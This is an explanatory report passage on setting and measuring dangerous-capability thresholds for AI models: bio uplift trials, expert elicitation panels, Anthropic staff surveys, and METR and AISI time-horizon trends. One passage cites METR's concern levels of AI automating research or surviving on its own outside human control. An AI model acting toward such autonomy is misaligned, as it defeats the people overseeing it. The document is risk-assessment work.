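A developer can choose m by working back from the level of risk it will accept. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters and specialists to imagine that someone repeated the laboratory trial with newer models, and to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3% if only 5% of novices with models succeeded, and 0.7% if 25% did while the control group stayed at 5%. If risk rises linearly between those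 answers, each extra percentage point of success adds 0.02 percentage points of risk. A developer unwilling to add more than 0.1 percentage points of risk would then set m at 2, because success could rise only from 5% to 10%. The forecasts are guesses, and they include laboratory accidents as well as attacks, but they at least give a reason for choosing 2 rather than 5.

### When "no significant difference" is compatible with a crossing

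In the invented example from the start, 10% of science graduates complete an exercise with internet search and 20% complete it with a model. If a trial has 50 people in each group, 5 might succeed without the model and 10 with it. The success rate is twice as high with the model, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.7 to 5.4. The interval includes 1, meaning no difference, so the researchers correctly report no significant difference.

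Suppose the developer had set m at 1.5. The best estimate would then be past the threshold, and the data would be compatible both with no effect and with an effect more than three times as large as m. A headline of "no significant difference" would lead most readers to think the model was safely below the threshold, which the trial had not shown.

If the true success rates are 10% and 20%, a trial of this size fails to find a significant difference about seven times in ten. With the same success rates, the researchers would need a little over 600 people in each group to put the whole confidence interval for the ratio above 1.5.

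The real laboratory trial has a milder form of the same problem. Its interval excludes a tripling of the success rate but not a doubling, so a developer could treat it as rule-out evidence if m is 3 but not if m is 2. If m is a difference in percentage points, the same counts give a 95% interval of about −10 to +7 points for the difference between the groups. That rules out a gain of 15 points, which Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, uses as an example of larger uplift in a post for METR (2026). It does not rule out the 5-point rise in the example based on Parry and colleagues' forecasts.

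Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and calculated that 150 people would be enough to detect that difference. But so few people completed the tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the results, they added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. It gave an uplift of 1.42 times for a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is the better estimate of how much models helped with individual steps, though its interval too includes both no effect and a doubling.

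Amazon's rule builds statistical significance into m. Gupta and colleagues required a gain of at least 10% of the scale, corrected their significance tests for the number of measures, and required the gain to appear both in plans made from scratch and in revised plans. These conditions reduce false alarms, but they also make the rule less likely to detect real uplift in a small trial, where significance is harder to reach. In biology, the study compared 49 plans written from scratch with the model to 90 written from scratch without it, and found no material uplift. To use that result as rule-out evidence, an evaluator would need to know that the upper end of each interval was below 10% of the scale.

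### How the control group limits the ratio

Uplift ratios depend heavily on how badly the control group does. In the Opus 4 trial the control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score with the model would have been an uplift of only 4 times, below Anthropic's cutoff of 5 times for significant additional risk. Anthropic's alternative cutoff, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to reach if it meant a gain of 80 percentage points, because the largest possible gain was 75. The trial could therefore show only that uplift was acceptable or that it was uncertain.

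A small change in the control score could also have moved Opus 4 across the lower line. Its 63% would have been more than 2.8 times the control score if that score had been below 22.5%. In a group of nine, one participant scoring 25 points lower would have been enough. As the internet improves or control groups learn to use it better, the control score rises and the ratio falls, so the model seems to have moved away from the threshold even though it hasn't changed.

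When almost nobody in the control group succeeds, the result depends on a few people. If 7 of the 77 participants with models had completed the laboratory sequence instead of 4, the ratio would have been 1.38 instead of 0.79. When successes are rare, it is therefore safer to report the counts, the ratio and the difference, and to set m for both the ratio and the difference beforehand.

Participants may also get less from a model than an attacker would. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often beat novices who had access to them, so the novices were adding errors or ignoring good advice. Righetti points out that participants may be slow to learn to use a model well, and that outside developers could take months to build tools that make it more useful. Other biases can lead trials to overestimate a model's effect. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials,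 which an attacker would have to obtain, and did not require participants to join the separate tasks into one continuous project. Righetti thinks nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

### Trials of newer models

AI companies launched four new frontier models while the laboratory trial ran. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 in the seventh week and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end, so the results mostly describe models from the spring of 2025. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Righetti considers skilled staff a greater obstacle than money, since a leading biology benchmark can cost about as much as the trial. He proposes large trials perhaps twice a year, with quicker tests for each release in between. This schedule works only if a developer can tighten safeguards after a release, which it can't do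 once it has published a model's weights.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported its own smaller trials of Claude Mythos Preview. It gave PhD-level biologists 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, against 6.6 for the 10 people with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. Anthropic had said it would consider an average below 1.8 notable, and the Mythos Preview group's average was 2.5 above that.

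That bar has an advantage over a ratio, because a weak control group can't inflate the result. But the share of protocols that work doesn't rise evenly as the average number of critical failures falls. If the 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent, about 1 protocol in 3,700 would have none at an average of 6.6, about 1 in 140 at an average of 4.3, and about 1 in 7 at an average of 1.8. Most of the gain in working protocols would come as the average neared the bar, while an evaluator who counted failures would see only steady progress. Even a flawless protocol would still have to be carried out in a laboratory, and Anthropic notes that this kind of work is difficult for experts.

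Newer models have also overtaken this one. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one of them as highly capable for biology research, and the company offers it only to vetted organisations. A trial for novel weapons is even harder to design. In a separate exercise, Anthropic asked ten PhD-level biologists to plan a catastrophic biological scenario with Mythos Preview. All ten had the model, so there was no control group, and graders compared their plans with the results for earlier models. No plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. To measure uplift against CB-2, researchers would need to recruit enough expert teams for a control group too, and agree in advance on what counts as success at something nobody has done before.

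## Asking experts where the threshold lies

An uplift trial produces an interval and a test produces a score, but someone still has to decide how much uplift is "significant" and which score matches the threshold. *Expert elicitation* is a structured way to collect numerical judgements from specialists and combine them. It can supply the cut-off score and the risk that a given score implies, such as the yearly chance of an attack that kills thousands of people, neither of which can be read from the scores themselves.

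*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) points out that someone has to quantify words such as "meaningfully" before anyone can apply a threshold. One evaluator could do this alone, but asking several people to answer separately and give reasons also shows how much the answer depends on who is asked.

### How a structured panel works

The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again, often for several rounds. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified version in which the experts also talk to one another between two private rounds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for SaferAI, a research organisation that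 works on AI risk management.

The organisers first brief the experts on the attacker, the target, the model's abilities and whatever evidence exists, such as past incidents and base rates. Specialists in virology or malware may never have had to state a probability, so the briefing also includes forecasting advice and practice questions.

Each expert then works alone and gives four numbers: a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Experts state their own confidence because people asked for a range at a fixed confidence, such as 90%, tend to make it too narrow. The organisers then have to convert the ranges to a common confidence before comparing them. Suppose two experts both answer "10% to 30%, best guess 20%", the first with 50% confidence and the second with 90%. If the organisers scale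 both ranges in proportion to a common confidence of 80%, the first expert's range becomes 4% to 36% and the second's becomes about 11% to 29%.

In the discussion, a facilitator shows the group its estimates and asks those with the highest and lowest to explain their reasoning. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and expose weak reasoning, and the experts don't have to agree. They make their first estimates privately beforehand so that the first or most senior speaker does not set everyone else's starting point. Afterwards, the experts privately revise their estimates, and the organisers combine the revised estimates mathematically.

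### From a written standard to a cut-off score

Examiners have long had to solve a similar problem. A licensing board may require doctors to be "safe to practise", and someone has to turn that phrase into a pass mark. In the Angoff method, each judge imagines a candidate who only just meets the standard and estimates that candidate's chance of succeeding at each item on the test. The sum of these chances is the score the judge expects from the candidate, and the average of these scores across judges is the pass mark.

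For a capability threshold, the borderline candidate would be the weakest model that meets the description. In this invented example, the threshold is that a model can "significantly help" a science graduate, and three judges consider how the borderline model would do on four laboratory-planning tasks.

| Task | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a routine procedure | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
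| Work out why an experiment failed | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Find an error in raw data | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Plan a project lasting several weeks | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Expected score out of 4 | 2.60 | 2.20 | 3.30 |

The average is 2.70 out of 4, or 67.5%, so a model that scores 62.5% is five percentage points short. The judges' own scores, however, have a standard deviation of 0.56, or 14 percentage points. With only three judges, a 95% interval for the cut-off runs from about 1.3 to the maximum of 4. The model could be well past the line or a long way below it. (This spread between judges is also a direct estimate of the uncertainty in the threshold's position, which the earlier probability formula needs and which developers do not publish.)

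The judges are within 0.05 of one another on the easiest task in the table and 0.45 apart on the hardest. Judge C probably believes that a model can't significantly help anyone unless it can plan a whole project, while B thinks good explanations and troubleshooting are nearly enough. Before the second round, an organiser could ask the group directly whether significant help requires the ability to plan a whole project.

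In the bookmark method, developed in the 1990s, each judge marks one point in a list of items instead of estimating a probability for every item. The organisers arrange the items from easiest to hardest, using data on how real candidates performed. Each judge goes through them and places a bookmark where the borderline candidate's chance of success would drop below two in three. In one common version, the cut-off is the ability needed for a two-in-three chance of success on the last item before the bookmark.

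If the three judges hold the same beliefs as before, A and B place the bookmark after the second task and C after the third. Suppose a two-in-three chance of success on the four tasks requires abilities of 20, 35, 50 and 80, respectively, on some scale. The placements are then 35, 35 and 50, with a median of 35. Placing a bookmark is quick, but the result is crude when there are few tasks. If C had put the model's chance on the last task at 67% instead of 65%, C's placement would have jumped from 50 to 80. The median would have stayed at 35, which is a good reason to use it.

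Both methods require judges to picture the borderline candidate. Teachers can usually do this because they have taught many students who barely passed. Nobody has worked with a model known to sit exactly at Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, so a judge would have to imagine one. A model might also pass a hard task and fail an easier one, in which case there is no single borderline candidate. Organisers could reduce the first problem by showing judges, between rounds, the scores of well-known models and what people managed to do with them.

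### What developers do instead

No published work appears to have used an Angoff or bookmark panel to set the cut-off for an AI capability threshold. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic's policy does not specify which evaluations would show that a model had passed either of its biological thresholds, so a panel would first need to agree on a test.

The closest published method is in *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks. An evaluator runs a model on tasks at several levels of difficulty, plots its success rate at each level, and finds the difficulty at which the curve falls to a rate chosen in advance, such as 10%. The chosen rate resembles the two-in-three rule in the bookmark method, but this method uses no judges and locates the model rather than the threshold. The choice of rate greatly affects the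 estimate. If a model succeeds at 100% of level 3 tasks, 60% of level 4, 15% of level 5 and 2% of level 6, its capability is about level 5.4 by the 10% rule and about 3.8 by a two-in-three rule. An evaluator who used one rule for the model and the other for the threshold would get the distance wrong by more than a level and a half.

At least one developer has relied on a single person's judgement to set a cut-off. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) includes a set of automated AI research tasks on which a score below 0.6 was meant to rule out a model's equivalence to an entry-level researcher. The person who designed the tasks chose that figure. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, so the test could no longer rule out equivalence. Because only one person chose the cut-off, readers can't tell whether a colleague would have chosen 0.5 or 0.8.

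Experts have had more influence over the wording of thresholds. After discussions among its member companies and biosafety specialists, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described an "emerging industry consensus" on a core biosafety threshold. This agreement is useful, but three judges can endorse the same wording and still place the threshold at 2.2, 2.6 and 3.3 out of 4.

### From hacking puzzles to the risk of an attack

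Researchers have done more work on the other missing number, the risk that a score implies. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour pilot workshop on one step of a cyberattack, the step where a criminal group writes malware and installs it on a large company's systems. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of succeeding without AI at 25%.

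The experts looked at five of the 40 hacking puzzles in Cybench, which lists how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The easiest of the five took 7 minutes and the hardest took five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that was the hardest one their model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read and answer alone, five to discuss and two and a half to revise.

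The experts concluded that the models of early 2025 raised the chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. These figures come from very few people. The organisers invited 20 experts, of whom 11 accepted and 7 answered all the questions. They then excluded 2 who had misread the question.

Discussion can bring experts' estimates closer together. In the raw answers to the easiest exercise, one expert's private estimate was 75%, while the other six gave between 25% and 35%. After five minutes of discussion, that expert came down to 30%, and all seven answers lay between 25.5% and 30%. A drop that large suggests that the discussion corrected a misunderstanding rather than just changing the expert's opinion about malware.

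The organisers had split the experts into two groups, and on the next exercise discussion barely changed the difference between them. Private estimates averaged 43% in one group and 27% in the other before each group talked, and about 42% and 28% afterwards. The more worried group thought that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them greatly. The other group thought that a model could solve every puzzle and still add little, because the puzzles were tidy and isolated while real malware development involves many connected problems.

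Both groups had the same information about the model but disagreed about what success at a puzzle means outside the test. Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of this kind would not help, and they recommend measuring the real steps more directly, for example through uplift studies. The experts also spent time asking what the question meant. Some asked whether the model could solve the puzzle once or every time, and others asked how good the company's defences were and how long the criminals had. The later version of the method answers the first of these questions by specifying that the model solves the hardest task more than nine times in ten.

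### Nine scenarios and fifty estimates each

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (December 2025) extended the approach to whole attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine scenarios and, for each, estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. Multiplying these gives an expected yearly loss, which they compared with and without AI. They estimated that the best models of the time raised expected losses in seven of the nine.

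A human panel covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine took part. The scenario had ten uncertain quantities and five levels of AI ability for each, so every expert had to give 50 estimates in each of two rounds, with a range and reasons for each estimate. This can take up to a month of part-time work. The organisers saved some effort by skipping any step that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time.

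For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) proposes the same kind of shortcut because a conventional Delphi study takes months to coordinate. SaferAI could compare simulated and human experts on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. For the scenario as a whole, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps because all five were the same model given different descriptions. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low, and Murray and colleagues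 advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Small errors grow when an evaluator multiplies many estimates. If an expert overstates each of ten quantities by 20%, the product is about six times too high (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). The result also depends on whether the evaluator averages the experts' estimates before or after multiplying. Suppose an attack has three steps, and one expert gives each a 90% chance while another gives each 30%. Multiplying first gives 73% and 3% for the whole attack, which average 38%. Averaging first gives 60% for each step and 22% for the attack. SaferAI kept each expert's answers together and averaged only at the end, because an expert who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the rest.

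Multiplying estimates can also leave out how people react. If an attack becomes profitable, more criminals will attempt it, and companies will spend more on defence. An expert who estimates the total damage directly can allow for both reactions, but two experts working this way may be picturing quite different attacks without anyone finding out. A sensible panel would answer the question both ways and look into any large difference between the two answers.

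GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* starts from a real-world capability instead of a test score. In a pilot survey, GovAI asked security experts and skilled forecasters to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop the rare kind of exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. This approach avoids the argument about puzzles, but someone still has to work out which test result would show that a quarter of such attackers could develop one of these exploits.

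### The virology milestone that arrived early

The largest study of this kind in biology is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, from 2025. The institute surveyed 46 specialists in biosecurity and laboratory biology and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. It asked them to estimate the chance that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if models reached various milestones.

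The median specialist put the chance at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% assuming a model could match the best of several teams of virologists on the VCT, a test of virology troubleshooting that appears on the task ladders of both Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that refused to accept a risk above 1% could therefore have used matching that team as its cut-off.

Most of the experts surveyed did not expect models to reach the milestone, on a test in their own field, until after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it, more than five years earlier than those experts expected. Models had probably also reached a second milestone, on long written questions about biological threats.

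Taken literally, the specialists' answers then implied a risk of 1.5%, five times their baseline. But later that year, months after o3's result, Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists for the same institute, and the median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The two panels had different members, and the later survey used a broader definition that also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion of damage. Even so, people seem to attach more risk to a milestone when it is hypothetical than after a model has reached it. This may be because they imagine that a model that passes the test will also have many other abilities, which the actual model turns out to lack.

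Another pair of answers fits this explanation. The median specialist put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, slightly less than the 1.5% for AI matching virologists on a written test. The first capability is surely more alarming, unless the experts assumed that a model which matched top virologists could do a great deal more. The 1.25% estimate fell to 0.4% if companies made their safeguards hard to get past and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The capability didn't change, so the risk estimate also depends on safeguards, and a developer can't use it to place a model on a scale of capability without holding the safeguards fixed.

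### Calibration and spread

People are well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Checking this requires outcomes, which a panel on bioweapons will hopefully never see. Organisers can instead add questions that will soon have answers and give more weight to the people who do well on them.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues provided such a check, because Parry and colleagues had collected predictions beforehand of how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

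| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Nearly everyone expected too much of the models. The virologists were furthest off, though the groups are small, so their ranking is uncertain. Perhaps people who have practised a technique for years forget how hard it was to learn. In the earlier survey, participants had expected too little of the models, at least on the virology test. An evaluator therefore can't correct a panel's errors by shifting all its answers in one direction. Experts probably underestimate how fast test scores rise and overestimate how much a high-scoring model helps a beginner in the lab, so a panel's estimate of how scores translate into help is likely to be wrong.

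Experts can disagree widely. In the first round of the same survey, the middle half of the forecasts for a large outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. When answers differ this much, the choice of average matters. Forecasts of 0.005%, 0.3% and 1%, for example, have a median of 0.3%, an arithmetic mean of 0.44% and a geometric mean of 0.11%, and an organiser could defend using any of these.

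After the respondents learned the trial's result and saw one another's forecasts, the range narrowed considerably. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. Presumably some of the narrowing came from learning and some from people moving towards the group, but we can't tell from the numbers alone how much came from each.

Experts should also give wider ranges when they are more likely to be wrong. SaferAI tested this by comparing the width of each expert's ranges with how far the expert's best guesses were from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, so some experts' ranges were hardly wider when they disagreed with the group. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline figure without AI, which the expert had apparently overlooked.

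### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic has used a much less formal kind of elicitation to decide whether Claude Opus 4.5, and then Opus 4.6, could replace a junior researcher. For Opus 4.6, it asked 16 of its technical staff whether three months of improvements to the tools and software around the model had a more than 50% chance of making it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher at the company.

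None of the 16 thought so. They said the model couldn't manage an ambiguous task lasting a week, didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities, and struggled to revise its plans when it got new information. Their estimates of how much more productive it made them ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

Anthropic's conclusion relied heavily on the survey because the automated tests could no longer show that the model was below the threshold. Opus 4.6 had scored at or near the maximum on most of one set of research tasks and had passed the cut-off of 0.6 on the other set.

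Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models. This time the company deliberately included people from infrastructure and maintenance roles, and the productivity estimates were more modest. Trends across the surveys are therefore hard to identify, because the answers could have changed with the model or with the choice of respondents. One question avoided this problem by asking staff to compare models directly, and nobody rated the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 as larger than the one from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5.

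In May 2026, METR published a review of this part of the report and judged that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report of the model automating a whole field of research.

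If none of 16 randomly chosen staff said "yes", a 95% upper limit on the share of all staff who would say "yes" is 17%. With 15 staff, the limit is 18%, so the missing response makes little difference. But these limits apply only to how common an opinion is, and even surveying everyone at Anthropic wouldn't show whether the opinion is right.

The coarse answers are a more serious fault if the aim is to estimate distance. Researchers had to answer "no" whether they saw a 2% or a 45% chance that Opus 4.6 could become a replacement within three months. If all 16 had believed 45%, the result would still have been 0 out of 16, for a model that was very nearly at the threshold. Asking for the probability would have taken no longer. Anthropic could also have asked how many months of improvement each person thought necessary, which would have given a distance in months. Its informal staff polls of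 October 2026, on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, show that the company still finds this sort of evidence useful.

METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that a model could greatly speed up research before it could replace anybody. Respondents could not report this when answering a question about replacement, even though half of them estimated their own productivity gain at 100% or more.

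### Who sits on the panel

Anthropic's staff know its models better than almost anyone, but they work for a company that would face extra costs if they said a model had crossed the threshold. Many employees of AI companies also own shares in their employers. Outside experts have interests too. A biosecurity specialist's funding may depend on the danger seeming serious, and a security firm sells protection against the attacks it is estimating. A developer that used its own model to simulate a panel of experts would still have a conflict of interest.

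No selection of experts removes these interests, but organisers can make them visible and keep any one of them from dominating. In its pilot, SaferAI put colleagues from the same organisation into different groups and published every estimate anonymously, with the experts' reasons. (One of the five authors was also a participant.) *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) goes further and recommends that developers set thresholds through deliberation among many kinds of stakeholder. That suits the question of how much risk is acceptable, on which a virologist has no special authority, better than the question of whether a novice could follow a protocol.

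### When the panel disagrees about the words

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises experts to reach consensus on whether a measured capability exceeds the threshold. The IDEA protocol deliberately does not require consensus, which is safer for vague thresholds because a group under pressure to agree may settle on a number while its members still mean different things by "significant".

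Suppose ten experts agree that a model roughly doubles the rate at which science graduates complete a demanding exercise. Six of them count a 1.5-fold increase as significant help and give a 90% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. The other four think significant help requires a fivefold increase and give a 1% chance. The average is 54%, which is far from every expert's estimate. The experts agree about the model's effect and disagree about what counts as significant help, but a reader who saw only the average would assume they were unsure about the model.

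The organisers can prevent this by asking every expert to estimate the effect and, separately, to say what size of effect would count as significant. They can then report the probability that the model crosses the threshold under each interpretation. In this case, they would report 90% if the threshold is one and a half times, and 1% if it is five times.

Choosing between the readings then means deciding what the developer promised, and expertise in virology doesn't settle that. The developer has to choose, ideally with outside input and before anyone on the panel has seen the model's scores. Anthropic rejected the literal reading of its novel-weapons threshold while assessing Claude Opus 4.7, so outsiders can't check whether the company would have read the words the same way if the model had been weaker.

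## Extrapolating trends to a crossing date

If Anthropic had asked its staff how many months of improvement Opus 4.6 still needed, they would have had to guess the pace of progress. A developer can also measure that pace. It fits a trend to a series of test results, decides which level on the test stands for the threshold, and reads off the date on which the trend reaches that level. If the results double at a steady rate, the calculation is

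time left = doubling time × log₂(threshold level ÷ current level)

The number of doublings left is the base-2 logarithm of the threshold divided by the model's current level. A model at 5 on some scale is three doublings below a threshold at 40 (10, 20, 40), so if each doubling takes six months, the trend reaches the threshold in 18 months.

### METR's time horizon

Most test scores don't suit this formula because they can't go above 100%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced a measure with no built-in ceiling, the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR had noticed that models often had the skills for each step of a task but struggled to string many steps together.

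A model's 50% *time horizon* is the length of task at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The length is how long a human expert needs, so it measures how hard the task is, and models usually finish several times faster than people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is

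P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness. OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, which together imply a b of about 0.83.

A model with a two-hour horizon cannot necessarily do everything a professional does in two hours. METR's human experts start each task with no background on the project, much like new employees, and someone familiar with it would be faster. Success also varies a lot between tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

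### GPT-5 and a 40-hour level

In November 2025, METR wrote that a horizon of 20 hours would still be below what a model needs to pose catastrophic risks by automating AI research or by surviving on its own outside human control. With 40 hours, a working week, as an illustrative level of concern, GPT-5's horizon of 2.28 hours was log₂(40 ÷ 2.28), or 4.13, doublings short.

METR's first paper gave a doubling time of seven months for the long-run trend and four months for more recent models. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time for 2025 at about 135 days.

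| Doubling time | Time left from August 2025 | Date of reaching 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 29 months | January 2028 |
| 135 days | 18 months | February 2027 |
| 4 months | 16.5 months | December 2026 |

The faster trend turned out to be about right. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that, according to the update, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Putting 3.6 months into the formula gives a crossing date of early November 2026, though nobody had that figure in August 2025.

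People who knew the data well still expected slower progress. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this forecast already looked much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours.

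The choice of success rate affects the crossing date about as much as the pace of the trend does. If the level of concern is 40 hours at an 80% success rate, GPT-5 was 6.5 doublings below it. The fast trend then puts the crossing in October 2027, and the slow one puts it in May 2029. A developer that publishes a date without the success rate omits an assumption that can move the date by a year.

### Models that METR could not yet test

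Automated research could become dangerous inside a company before it releases anything, so testing only finished models is too late. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes the GPT-5 evaluation as an assessment of "a new model, or near-future models". To cover near-future models, METR asked whether "incremental development" beyond GPT-5 could lead to danger. It counted an improvement as incremental if it was no larger than the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5 and involved no important change to the model's design or to what it can access. If that step was about one doubling, the next model would have a horizon of about four and a half hours, still about three doublings below 40 hours.

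This definition is weak because it assumes the size of the next improvement, which a forecast should estimate. A developer might make an improvement of that size in two months or in ten. METR acknowledged that the approach was circular, and in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it asked instead how capable OpenAI's models could become within six months.

METR resampled its data many times and estimated a growth rate and a horizon for the new model from each sample. It then moved the starting date back by 60 days, in case OpenAI had been using an equally capable model internally before the release, and projected each estimate forward. For every future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections as the worst case. The measured horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, and the worst case for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought most other reasonable ways of extending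 the trend would stay below 20 hours, so it used 20 hours as its upper bound.

METR also had to explain how a 20-hour time horizon relates to danger. One of its two levels of concern was AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times faster. METR argued that understanding and correcting a model's code in detail probably takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. A model that fails half of its 20-hour tasks needs a lot of checking, and researchers who still have to check everything can't become ten times faster. Most other forecasts don't give a reason like this for believing that a particular horizon is too short to be dangerous.

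The projection had little margin. In February 2026, METR's central estimate of the horizon for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, close to its worst case for OpenAI in April. This is not a strict test of the projection, which covered only OpenAI's models. By 8 May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the test could not have shown it if a model had passed 20 hours by then.

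### How fast the length of hacking tasks is doubling

The UK AI Security Institute applies the same idea to cybersecurity. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that the horizon for hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025 the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

AISI gives a model self-contained tasks in which it must find and exploit a weakness in a system. The human baseline is experts' actual working time for just over a third of the tasks and experts' estimates for the rest. AISI uses an 80% success rate and limits the model to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per task, so that it can compare old and new models on equal terms. It then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models of each period. The doubling time stays between 4.1 and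 5.0 months when any one model is left out. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used METR's method with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

A forecast based on these figures would soon have proved wrong, even though the figures looked solid. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's tasks. Eight hours is 4.9 doublings away, so the trend would have reached it around the start of 2029 with a doubling time of eight months, or in September 2027 with one of 4.7 months. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was completing all six of the tasks that take people eight hours or more, every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and completed the sixth once AISI removed the token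 limit.

Six tasks is a small sample, and AISI has little data on how long they take humans. The longest takes 12 hours, so the results can't show where Mythos Preview would begin to fail. Without the token limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit understates what models can do, and it probably makes the trend look slower too, because newer models benefit more from extra tokens.

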